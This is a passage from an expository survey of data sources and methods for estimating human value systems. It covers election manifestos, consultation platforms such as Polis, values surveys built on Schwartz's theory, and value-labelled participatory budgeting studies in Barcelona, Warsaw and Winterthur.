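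With the attributes in place, a researcher can fit the same utility model as for train routes, using percentages of a programme in place of minutes and francs. Someone still has to connect the categories to values. Law and order is plausibly about security, but welfare state expansion could be about equality, security or benevolence. (Other researchers label the values in manifesto sentences directly.)

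The number of parties limits what the model can learn, because everyone in an election faces the same short list. Six parties differ in only five independent ways, so from programmes and votes alone the model can estimate at most five weights for the electorate as a whole. With 56 categories, many different sets of weights would fit the results equally well. Researchers can reduce the categories to two or three values, or pool many elections. Pooling brings in hundreds of parties, but it assumes that devoting 12% of a programme to the environment means much the same in Brazil in 2002 as in Sweden in 2018.

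The repair also assumes that voters respond to the party's programme, which few people read. Some may pick up the main points from the news, in which case the coding is a fair substitute for what they know. Others may have an idea of the party that is quite different from its programme. The CSES data allow a partial check. If a respondent places a party at 8 on the left-right scale and the experts place it at 4, the programme probably doesn't describe what that respondent was voting for or against.

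The assumption fails completely for some candidates on the Dublin North ballots. Three of the 12 candidates belonged to the same party, Fianna Fáil, and would have the same scores on every value. The model would therefore give even odds on any pair of them, although many voters must have had a favourite for reasons of personality or locality. Two other candidates had no party, so there was no party programme to code for them.

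Researchers could describe candidates individually if they had the information. The Comparative Candidates Survey collects answers from the candidates themselves, and its dataset (CCS, 2025) covers 13 elections in 11 countries.

Voting advice applications ask users questions that parties or candidates have already answered. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, for example, shows users a few dozen policy statements, which they can accept, reject or answer neutrally. It then shows them which parties agree with them most. Switzerland's smartvote does this for individual candidates. The record of one session is a row of answers, sometimes with marks for the issues the user cares about most.

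That is close to what a value learner needs, because the options have clear descriptions and each person gives many responses. But people choose to use these tools, and those who do tend to be more interested in politics than the average voter. Some click through several times to see which answers would match them with a different party. Political opinions are also sensitive personal data under European privacy law, so the parties' answers are much easier to get than the users'.

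### Votes on statements

In online consultations on platforms such as Polis, Remesh and Make.org, participants write short proposals and say whether they agree or disagree with each other's, rather than voting for parties or candidates. Taiwan used Polis when working out how to regulate Uber, and the United Nations has used Remesh in peace-building.

A vote on a statement concerns a single idea, rather than the many in a party's programme. The statement itself describes the option, so a learner doesn't have to assume that voters read a programme. Participants write the statements, so they can raise concerns that the organisers hadn't thought of.

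Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compiled 14 datasets from the three platforms. They took seven from Polis and three from Remesh, and released four new ones from Make.org. Each dataset is a matrix with a row for every participant and a column for every statement, where a cell holds 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement, or is empty. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

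| Dataset | Platform | Votes | Participants | Statements | Votes per person | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Europe | Make.org | 892,273 | 54,421 | 4,366 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Healthcare (France) | Make.org | 226,010 | 25,058 | 1,331 | 9 | 0.7% |
| Taxation (Germany) | Make.org | 16,204 | 1,050 | 25 | 15 | 62% |
| Improving Bowling Green (US) | Polis | 226,136 | 2,031 | 896 | 111 | 12% |
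| Uber in Taiwan | Polis | 49,996 | 1,921 | 197 | 26 | 13% |
| Campus protests (US) | Remesh | 6,066 | 309 | 1,020 | 20 | 2% |

The matrices are sparse because the number of statements grows but the number each person is willing to read does not. At ten seconds each, the 4,366 statements about Europe would take 12 hours to read. If a consultation doubles its participants and its statements, it has four times as many cells to fill but only about twice as many votes. Early participants also miss statements written later. The German tax consultation avoided the problem by having only 25 statements, though its participants cast no more votes each than those in the European one.

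Sparse votes make it hard to compare people. If the European consultation had shown its statements at random, two participants with 16 votes each would have had about a 1 in 17 chance of voting on any of the same statements. Platforms often respond by predicting the missing votes. Polis fills an empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and Remesh bases its predictions on the wording of statements and patterns in the other votes. Lequeu and colleagues test how much such predictions distort the overall picture of opinion, but the first precaution is to check whether a program filled in any of the votes in a file.

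Another limitation would remain even if everyone voted on everything. A participant can support both lower taxes and better hospitals without having to choose between them. Their votes show which aims they approve of, but show little about how much of one they would give up for another, and a value system consists of those trade-offs. Participatory budgeting ballots are better in this respect, because they limit the money or the number of votes each participant can allocate.

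Remesh collects some comparisons by asking participants which of two statements they prefer. Lequeu and colleagues removed these from their version so that data from the three platforms would match, and dropped neutral votes for the same reason. The original Remesh files are a better source for estimating value systems, since the discarded comparisons bear most directly on people's priorities.

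## Using values surveys

Values surveys ask people directly about the priorities that votes on statements leave out. They also reach a more representative sample of the public than budget votes or online consultations, because survey teams choose whom to approach instead of relying on volunteers.

### What the surveys ask, and whom

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and covered more than 90 countries, according to the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey*. Its questions cover religion, gender equality, democracy, social trust and happiness, among other topics. The European Values Study began in the same year and asks similar questions in Europe. Its traditional topics include work, family, religion, morality and national identity. For the 2026 wave, the team added topics from European Union policy documents, such as the rule of law and the welfare state,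 according to the study's *Survey 2026*.

The European Social Survey runs every two years in about 30 countries. It has over 200 questions on subjects such as immigration, climate change, crime and trust in institutions. It is the most useful of the three for a value learner because every round includes questions designed to measure a person's basic values.

| Survey | Newest complete round | Round in progress | Where to get the data |
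|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Wave 7 (2017–2022) | Wave 8, since January 2024 | Survey website, free |
| European Values Study | Wave 5 (2017) | Wave 6, since December 2025 | GESIS data archive, free |
| European Social Survey | Round 11 (2023–24) | Round 12, since September 2025 | Survey data portal, free after login |

The first two surveys share many questions, and their teams publish a joint file with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions (European Values Study, *New dataset versions*). The European Social Survey released its full Round 11 data, covering 31 countries, in November 2025. Its team scheduled a first release of Round 12 for November 2026 and a second for April 2027 (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026, *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*).

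All three surveys aim for samples that represent the whole adult population, and the European Social Survey also includes people aged 15 to 17. Many people they approach don't answer. In Britain, UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) gives response rates of 28% for face-to-face interviews and 39% for self-completed questionnaires. Both rates are far higher than the turnout of under 5% in Warsaw's citywide budget vote, but the people who answer still differ from those who don't. Early Round 12 results suggest that the self-completed questionnaires over-represent educated people in many countries and under-represent people who aren't citizens.

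### Schwartz's theory of basic values

The values questions in the European Social Survey come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory holds that people across cultures distinguish ten basic values, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, hedonism |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
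| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism |

Benevolence is care for the people close to you, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Hedonism also has something in common with openness to change, and some researchers put it in that category.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values motivate compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Somebody who wants power over others will often have to act against universalism, for example, while achievement and power are easy to pursue together. The circle gives a value learner a rough check on its estimates, because few people should rank both power and universalism at the top. A 2012 revision of the theory divides the circle more finely into 19 values, for example by splitting security into personal safety and the safety of society.

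Schwartz's questionnaire presents portraits of imaginary people rather than asking respondents to rate words like "tradition". Respondents say how much each person is like them, with answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait in the new version reads, "It is important to this person to be wealthy." The first 11 rounds of the European Social Survey used 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

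### From one person's answers to priorities

Suppose a teacher fills in the 21-item version. The data file codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so the researcher first subtracts each answer from 7 so that higher numbers mean greater importance. The researcher then averages the answers for each value. Finally, the researcher mean-centres these scores by subtracting the average of all 21 answers, which for this teacher is 84 / 21 = 4, from each one.

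| Value | Answers (after reversal) | Average | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Security | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Hedonism | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Conformity | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Tradition | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Stimulation | 3, 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Power | 2, 2 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

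Centring doesn't change the order of the teacher's values, but it matters when we compare her with other people. Suppose her neighbour also averages 5.5 on security, and he rates almost every portrait as like him, so his overall average is 5. His centred score for security is only +0.5. Without centring, a learner would estimate that the two care equally about security, although it is one of her top priorities and only slightly above average for him.

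Centring assumes that differences in people's average ratings come from how they use the scale. Some people may care more about everything, and centring removes that information. This loss is small for a value learner, because a value system records only relative importance.

We can rank the teacher's values by her centred scores, but turning the scores into weights is harder. One simple rule divides each average by the sum of all ten averages, which gives benevolence a weight of 0.15 and power 0.05. Another takes the exponential of each centred score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.38 and 0.007. Benevolence is three times as important as power under the first rule and 55 times as important under the second. We can't tell from her answers which rule is right, because she never had to give up some benevolence to get more power. By contrast, when a train traveller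 pays 10 francs to save half an hour, we learn how they trade money against time.

### Priorities without decisions

A survey also doesn't record decisions, so it can't show how a value applies to a concrete option. We can't infer from the teacher's high score for security whether she would vote for a flood wall, better street lighting or neither. Two people with identical scores might even disagree about a nuclear power station, one opposing it for fear of an accident and the other supporting it for fear of blackouts.

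In the terms used for the Swiss trains, the survey gives something close to a value system but no grounding. Interviewing more people wouldn't provide the grounding, because the questionnaire doesn't cover it.

The same files offer a partial remedy. Respondents to the European Social Survey also give their opinions on subjects such as immigration and climate policy, so a researcher can check whether people who score high on security favour stricter border controls. The open dataset *ESS11_4countries_values* (2026) is a convenient place to start because it has Round 11 answers from Portugal, Spain, France and the United Kingdom, along with the code that turns them into scores for Schwartz's four groups. But a correlation across people doesn't show that any particular respondent had security in mind when answering the question about borders.

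### Building value systems from the European Values Study

Researchers in artificial intelligence have used survey answers to represent both people's values and their decisions. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, by Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), gives the calculation in the most detail. The aim was to choose laws that fit a society's values, using three questions from the 2017 European Values Study.

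Serramia and colleagues derived two values, religion and permissiveness, from the question "How important is religion in your life?" They counted people who called religion important as preferring religion, and everyone else as preferring permissiveness. Each value's weight was the share of people counted as preferring it. In Sweden, 371 people were counted as preferring religion and 818 as preferring permissiveness, so the weights were 0.31 and 0.69.

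The decisions were whether to permit adoption by homosexual couples and whether to permit divorce. For adoption, the researchers used a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, with answers x from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). For divorce, they used a question about whether it can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Two formulas put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1:

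Adoption: −(x − 3) / 2

Divorce: (x − 5.5) / 4.5

The researchers measured how strongly a decision promotes a value by averaging the answers of the people assigned to that value. Religious Swedes averaged 0.44 on adoption by homosexual couples, so the researchers recorded that, in Sweden, such adoption promotes the value of religion to a degree of 0.44. The total for permitting adoption is then 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

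| | Sweden | Czech Republic | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Adoption: religious people | 0.44 | −0.09 | −0.64 |
| Adoption: everyone else | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| Adoption: total | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| Divorce: religious people | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.33 |
| Divorce: everyone else | 0.76 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Divorce: total | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.29 |

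The method recommends permitting an action if its total is positive and prohibiting it if the total is negative. It therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

This result does not depend on grouping people by their values. Each weight is a group's share of the respondents, and each link is that group's average answer, so multiplying them and adding up gives the average answer of the whole country, apart from small differences due to people who skipped a question. Grouping Swedes by eye colour would also have given 0.56.

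The links also matter much more than the weights. Giving Sweden Albania's weights lowers its total for adoption only from 0.56 to 0.49, while giving it Albania's links lowers the total to −0.60. Serramia and colleagues conclude that countries interpret the same value differently, and note that religious Swedes view adoption and divorce more favourably than non-religious Albanians do. Another possible explanation is that opinions on these actions depend on much besides religion, and the method attributes all of it to the value.

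The choice of values is open to question too. Nobody asked the respondents about permissiveness. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) apply the same method to 34 countries in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. They consider secularism as an alternative, but prefer permissiveness because it relates to sexual freedom and so suits their questions, which are about homosexual couples and divorce. A respondent who finds religion unimportant and disapproves of divorce still counts as preferring permissiveness.

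Both groups of researchers present these value systems as illustrations. The systems work well enough as test data for methods that merge many value systems into one or, as in Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues' *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), into several, but they are poor evidence of what Swedes or Albanians value. A better design would measure values separately from decisions, for example with Schwartz's questionnaire, and then test the links between the two on decisions that were not used to estimate those links.

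### Comparability and conduct

Critics of the surveys often start with the wording. Many portraits in the old Human Values Scale contained two statements. The one for conformity described someone who thinks people should do what they're told, and who also thinks people should follow rules even when nobody is watching. A respondent who agrees with only one of these has no good answer. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version with 20 single-sentence portraits, which the European Social Survey adopted in Round 12. But stimulation, hedonism and tradition now have only one portrait each, so one careless tick can change a person's score for that value a lot. Researchers also can't directly compare scores from the old and new versions.

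Comparing countries is harder still, because the same answer has to mean the same thing in Arabic, Polish and French. The new portraits use "they" to avoid specifying a gender, but most of the survey's other languages have no equivalent. In French, "la personne" leads to the feminine pronoun "elle". Interviewers tested the new version on 21 people in Germany, including refugees, before it went into use. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should describe themselves before the war or now, and one comment was that a portrait about a strong state didn't specify which state. The team added the word "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" means the country where the respondent lives.

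These repairs help with misunderstandings, but people in two countries can understand a question and still use the answer options differently. Researchers test for this by checking whether the answers to different portraits relate to each other in the same way in each country. Sommer and colleagues cite evidence that people in over 60 countries distinguish the 19 values. This supports the theory, but when they wrote, nobody had run such a test on the new portraits.

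Answers also depend on the survey method. A respondent may hesitate to tell an interviewer that being wealthy is very important to them, but admit it on paper. In Round 12 of the European Social Survey, most countries collect half their answers through interviews and half through self-completed questionnaires so that researchers can measure the difference. From Round 13, the survey will use only self-completed questionnaires.

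People also don't always act on the values they report. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with reports of how often they behaved in ways that express them. The match was strong for stimulation and tradition but weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. This may be because social pressure makes most people help their friends, whether or not they prioritise benevolence. The weak match means that a learner can't safely predict helpful behaviour from a benevolence score, but if social pressure is the cause, it doesn't show that people misreport their values.

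### Survey questions for language models

Researchers also use survey answers to evaluate language models. GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, it records the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and measure which countries' answers are most similar to the model's. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers most similar to those from the United States and some European and South American countries.

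WorldValuesBench, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2024 from the World Values Survey, tests how well a model predicts individual respondents' answers. Each of its more than 20 million examples gives the model a respondent's demographic details and one question.

These datasets are good for finding out whose opinions a model reflects, but neither adds information about human values beyond what is in the surveys. GlobalOpinionQA removes some, because it keeps only national percentages. The percentages don't show which answers came from the same person, so they can't be used to calculate that person's average or rank their priorities. A value learner should use the original survey files instead.

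### Judgements in concrete situations

The most basic criticism of values questionnaires is that people apply their values in specific situations, not in the abstract. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of someone who normally values freedom over safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with Re3Culture, a new dataset that records the same people's answers both in the abstract and in specific situations.

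More than 700 people took part, at least 150 from each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, then moved on to specific questions about subjects such as family, work and religion. They each picked a question that seemed realistic, important and distinctive of their culture, chose the values relevant to it, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by that ranking. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expects. The dataset has records for over 6,000 questions.

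To compare the two kinds of answer, the researchers used a language model to translate the values people had ranked into Schwartz's ten values. For each pair of values that a participant had ranked differently on a question, they checked whether the participant's questionnaire put the two in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other people's questionnaires predicted the order less well the more they differed from the participant's own, so the scores contain a little information about how a person judges a specific question.

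One reason is that priorities changed with the topic, which a single list of weights can't reproduce. On average, conformity outranked self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice, while self-direction ranked far higher in questions about personal life choices.

The 53% figure probably understates what questionnaires can do, because the language model's translation and the questionnaire's short scales both add errors. A profile should also describe a person's average priorities better than their priorities on any one question, but many uses of a value learner involve single decisions.

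Re3Culture is also evidence against using national averages, which the value systems built from the European Values Study rely on. In the questionnaire answers, the typical gap between demographic groups within one culture was 0.306 on the researchers' measure, not much smaller than the gap of 0.354 between cultures.

The reasons people gave are the most useful part of the dataset, because people with different values can give the same answer, and a vote would record only the answer. For example, one participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the participant from China was concerned about public safety and social order.

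Yao and colleagues also checked whether participants' written answers fitted their value rankings. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the participant's values, which is unsurprising because participants were told to write answers that followed their rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answer unchanged, the figure fell only to 84.5%. This suggests that many answers would fit either order, so the text alone is a weak guide to which value came first.

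For a value learner, these records come closer than any questionnaire to linking values with decisions. Unlike choice data, they contain no rejected options, because participants wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. As with stated choices, participants also gave up nothing by answering as they did.

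## Attaching values to options by judgement or rule

Values questionnaires record priorities without decisions, and budget ballots record decisions without priorities. To connect the two, somebody has to work out which values a playground or a cycle path serves. Researchers whose data lack these value labels can ask people to judge each option, calculate an indicator, reuse the categories that a city has given its projects, or write a rule over the options' attributes. (They can also look for values in what people write, which takes different methods.)

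| Method | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judges score each option | Reading time for every option and every judge | Judges mean different things by the value, or all share one background |
| Measured indicator | Data or a simulation to calculate it from | The number captures only part of the value |
| Existing categories | Almost nothing | The topic of a project doesn't show which values it serves or harms |
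| Rule over attributes | Agreeing on the rule | People in other circumstances mean something else by the value |

### Scores from judges

Every year a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, invites residents chosen by lot to divide money among cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which 38 residents considered 121 proposals. The residents first agreed on eight "impact fields", such as curiosity and learning, support for newcomers, and tradition and history. They then divided points among the fields, which gave curiosity a weight of 19% and tradition 6%. Before the decision day, each resident read about 30 proposals at home and tagged each with the fields that seemed to fit, so each proposal had about nine readers on average.

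The foundation paid each resident 500 francs, or 19,000 in total, which is about 5% of the money the residents gave out. The payment also covered several meetings, so the labels alone cost less. But the work grows with the number of options, and nine readings for each of the 37,522 projects in Pabulib would mean almost 338,000 readings.

Experts, rather than residents, could attach values to options, and a few of them may be enough. Political scientists do this kind of work for the Chapel Hill survey when they place parties on scales. An ecologist knows better than most residents whether a teaching garden will help the local wildlife, but has no special knowledge of what residents mean by sustainability.

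Judges can also disagree about what a value requires. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. If one judge scores gun control at 1 on security and another scores it at −1, the average is 0, which neither judge believes and which is also the score for an option that has nothing to do with security. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", grouping people who interpret it alike, or having people discuss the term until they agree on it.

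### Measured indicators

An indicator is a number that stands in for a value. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, scored equality as 1 − 2 × Gini, which runs from 1 down to −1. They applied it to a simulated society in which 200 people pay taxes, ten of them try to evade, and the state invests the revenue and shares it out. They scored fairness as the share of evaders who ended up in the poorest fifth of society, rescaled to the same range.

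With the formulas in place, a program could search for the best tax system without further judgement. The system it found for fairness scored 0.93, meaning that about 96% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. But it made many law-abiding people poorer too, because it took most of its money from the wealthier groups, where undetected evaders tended to be. Few people would call that fair, but the fairness formula counted only evaders. Montes and Sierra describe both formulas as proxies for the values.

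Small choices in the formula matter too. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) measures equity in a water supply as 1 − Gini, calculated across people instead of villages. Suppose a village of 10 people has 20 litres each and a town of 90 has 60 litres each. Equity is 0.94 if we count people and 0.75 if we count the two settlements. The village's shortage barely lowers the first figure because so few people live there.

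The scale also matters. A Gini index of 0.5 gives 0.5 under this formula and 0 under Montes and Sierra's. If 0 means that an option does not affect equality, the same distribution promotes equality under this formula and is neutral under theirs.

### Project categories

Categories are the easiest labels to get for budget votes because city staff or the people proposing projects have often chosen them already. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) uses nine categories, including education, sport and urban greenery, to study how the counting rule affects what gets built. Under the method of equal shares, an alternative to funding projects in order of votes, each voter controls an equal slice of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters' slices can pay for it. Maharjan and colleagues calculated that equal shares would have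 reduced the average share of spending that went to public space by about 7 percentage points and to urban greenery by about 6, while education, culture and welfare would have gained.

They could include only 345 of the 810 votes then in Pabulib because the rest lacked the necessary categories. They describe their results as "anticipated" impact. A project's category can show what it is about, but not whether it will work.

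Categories are a poor guide to values for two further reasons. They don't record harm, so a car park that replaces a lawn may count towards public transit and roads without counting against urban greenery. They also depend on how freely the person filling in the form assigned them, as with the Wawer minigolf course, which had six.

### Rules over attributes

If the options have measured attributes, a short rule can label all of them, as the rules for the Swiss train routes did. But a rule that suits one community may not suit another. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives the example of uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for help with everyday tasks. In a community of single mothers, fairness meant a balance of give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered it. A community that supported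 older people rejected this rule, since the older people would ask for help without volunteering. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

Even the first meaning allows more than one rule. Osman and d'Inverno compare a member's requests either with the number of times they offered help or with the number of times somebody chose them to help. A mother who asked for help 6 times, offered it 12 times and was chosen 3 times satisfies the first rule but not the second.

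Osman and d'Inverno recommend storing a value as a branching diagram, with the general idea at the top, more specific versions below it and checkable rules at the bottom. A specific version can belong to more than one general idea. Equal treatment, for example, comes under both social justice and equality. Anyone who reuses a "fairness" label can then see which version of fairness it refers to. The rules are easy to run, but it took meetings with each community to find out that different communities needed different rules.

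### Scoring budget proposals against a government's values

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) give the most complete worked example of constructed labels in participatory budgeting, in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*. They wanted to choose projects that both suit the voters and fit the government's values, because normally only 1% to 15% of eligible people vote, while an elected government also represents those who don't.

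The method gives each proposal a promotion score for each value, from −1 (strongly hinders it) to 1 (strongly promotes it), with 0 for no relation. For instance, pedestrianising a city centre promotes environmentalism and hinders mobility, and pedestrianising one street has a weaker effect on both.

The government's ranking of the values then determines how much each score counts. A value's relevance is

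r(v) = 1 + the sum of the relevances of all values ranked below v

The lowest value gets 1, the next gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the one above that gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A proposal's alignment is the weighted sum of its scores:

alignment = r(v₁) × score on v₁ + r(v₂) × score on v₂ + …

Suppose a council ranks environmentalism above security and security above mobility, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. A plan to pedestrianise some streets scores 0.5 on environmentalism, 0 on security and −1 on mobility. Its alignment is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the plan fits the council's values. For a council with the reverse ranking, the plan's alignment is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 4 × (−1) = −3.5.

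The scores matter as well as the ranking. If a more sceptical judge gave the plan 0.2 on environmentalism, the first council's total would fall to −0.2, and the plan would count against its values.

This relevance formula weights the top of the ranking heavily, because each value counts for more than all the values below it combined. With ten values and no ties, the top one has a relevance of 512. Serramia and colleagues present the formula as a simple choice, and their method works with any numbers that preserve the ranking.

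The method scores each set of projects by its total votes and total alignment. It excludes sets that exceed the budget or contain incompatible or redundant projects. It also excludes any set that another set beats on one total without doing worse on the other. Two rules from bargaining theory then each pick a compromise from the remaining sets. The Nash rule takes the set with the largest product of total votes and total alignment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule looks for a set that comes about equally close to the highest possible votes and the highest possible alignment.

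### Barcelona and Warsaw

The first case study was Barcelona's 2020–2023 participatory budget, in which about 40,000 people took part and ten districts shared €30 million. Serramia and colleagues inferred a value by hand from each area of spending in the city's action plan and set the value's relevance to that area's share of the money. They did not use the relevance formula or the scale from −1 to 1. The last column below shows what the formula would have given for the same order.

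| Value | Spending (€ million) | Relevance used (share of spending) | Relevance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 403.2 | 0.195 | 512 |
| Equality | 392.4 | 0.190 | 256 |
| Security | 373.8 | 0.181 | 128 |
| Ecology | 246.7 | 0.119 | 64 |
| Culture | 164.2 | 0.079 | 32 |
| Housing | 163.5 | 0.079 | 16 |
| Education | 161.8 | 0.078 | 8 |
| Economic growth | 108.2 | 0.052 | 4 |
| Sport | 28.0 | 0.014 | 2 |
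| Healthcare | 23.8 | 0.012 | 1 |

The promotion scores came from the categories that city staff had given the proposals. A proposal scored 1 on a value if it was in the matching category and 0 otherwise. The aim was to avoid speculation, but it also meant that no proposal could be scored as hindering a value.

The two relevance columns can rank the same proposals in opposite orders. In the Sants district, one proposal would renew the plants and a children's area, which counted as ecology and equality, and another would pedestrianise a street, which counted as social welfare. The first has the higher alignment by share of spending (0.31 against 0.20), but the second has the higher alignment by the formula (512 against 320).

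Spending is also a doubtful measure of a government's priorities. Healthcare comes last in the table, but according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Spain Public*, Spain's regions are responsible for health services, and municipalities only help to manage basic ones. So Barcelona's council might care a lot about health and still spend little on it.

The results for Sants were as follows, with each figure as a percentage of the highest total that any affordable set could reach.

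| Selection | Votes | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the city funded | 60% | 24% |
| Most votes | 100% | 87% |
| Nash rule | 98% | 91% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | 90% | 95% |
| Most alignment | 86% | 100% |

Across the ten districts, the Nash selections averaged 98.3% of the possible votes and 96.6% of the possible alignment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky selections averaged 96.7% and 97.3%.

The second case study applied the same method to Warsaw's 2021 vote, which covered 18 districts and a citywide budget. The Nash selections averaged 97.3% of the possible votes and 96.5% of the possible alignment, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky selections averaged 96.7% of both. Votes and alignment conflicted more in the citywide vote. Maximising alignment alone would have kept only 72% of the possible votes, and maximising votes alone would have kept 82% of the possible alignment, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky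 selections each kept at least 95% of both.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a city can respect the government's values without overriding its voters. But most of the improvement in Sants came without using any value labels. Barcelona funded projects in order of votes, and the first four used up most of the money, leaving room for only one more. Choosing the affordable set with the most votes raised alignment with the government's values from 24% to 87%, mainly because it funded 11 projects instead of five. When no project has a negative score, funding another one can't lower the total.

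The Winterthur results are similar. The final selection scored 86 on the residents' impact fields, and two alternatives scored 71 and 68.5. But the final selection contained 43 projects and the alternatives contained 33 and 35, so all three scored about two points per project.

This exercise revealed nothing about voters' values in either city, because the values and their weights came from the government's budget and the ballots supplied only vote totals. Abia Alonso and colleagues, one of whom led the budgeting study, later described it as balancing votes with "societal values" and as satisfying people who hadn't voted, though those people weren't surveyed in the study.

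### How a label can determine the result

Researchers could also use these labels to study the voters, by checking which values attract the most support. Among the 11 Sants proposals that Serramia and colleagues list with votes and labels, those labelled ecology received 7,487 votes and those labelled social welfare received 7,344, so residents appear to care about the two equally.

Two of the social welfare proposals, however, would pedestrianise streets, which Serramia and colleagues use as an example of promoting environmentalism when they explain promotion scores. Moving these two proposals to ecology gives it 11,596 votes and leaves social welfare with 3,235. This makes the residents look like committed environmentalists, although their ballots have not changed.

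Constructed labels introduce circularity. They reflect the labeller's beliefs about which projects serve which values, and those beliefs then appear in the model's output as findings about the voters. A more sophisticated model would have the same problem, because the labels are part of its input.

The labels also affected which projects won. In Sants, the Nash rule started from the most popular set and replaced a superblock (a group of streets closed to most through traffic) with a pedestrianised street. The street had 378 fewer votes, but it was labelled social welfare, while the superblock was labelled ecology. The two proposals have much the same purpose. If both had been labelled ecology, the swap would have lost votes and gained nothing.

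### Reducing the circularity

Using several annotators helps, provided they work separately and don't know how people voted. If six of nine readers tag a pedestrianised street as ecology and four tag it as social welfare, it can score 0.67 on ecology and 0.44 on social welfare, and nobody has to choose between the categories. But annotators with similar backgrounds may share the same assumptions. In Winterthur, 24 of the 38 residents who tagged proposals had a university-level education, and all 38 had helped to define the impact fields. They also rated the proposals in the same exercise, so some may have given more tags to the projects they liked.

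Researchers should publish each annotator's labels as well as the average. An average of 0.5 could mean that every annotator saw a moderate benefit or that half saw a large one and half saw none. Only the second is evidence that people disagree about the value, and in that case comparing the weights they give it would be misleading.

Serramia and colleagues released their code and data, including the relevance of each value, so other people can also recompute the results with different labels. Mohamed, Bierkens and colleagues (2026) built this kind of test into *Operationalizing Equity in Quantitative Water Resources Systems Modeling*, their study of water planning in Brazil's Federal District, which has a high risk of drought and large differences in income. They searched for the best plans under three equity principles, which were Rawlsian (putting the worst-off first), utilitarian (total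 benefit) and sufficientarian (whether everyone has enough). The choice of principle changed the trade-offs between the plans and how good each plan appeared, which they could not have shown using only one principle.

In some datasets, the values attached to an option can differ between voters. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use records from a consultation on policy options in which each participant has their own value-option matrix, a table of ones and zeros showing which values are relevant to which options. Other researchers inferred these tables from the reasons participants gave for their choices. For example, one resident's support for a pedestrianised street can count towards ecology and her neighbour's towards social welfare. Somebody still has to interpret what each person wrote, but no longer has to assume that everyone supports a project for the same reason.

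## Finding values in written text

A resident who votes for solar panel subsidies may be worried about the climate, or may just want a lower electricity bill. The vote is the same either way, so only the resident's stated reason can distinguish the two motives. The difference matters when the options change. If the council offered a cheap gas contract instead, a resident worried about the climate would probably oppose it, while one who wanted a lower bill might welcome it.

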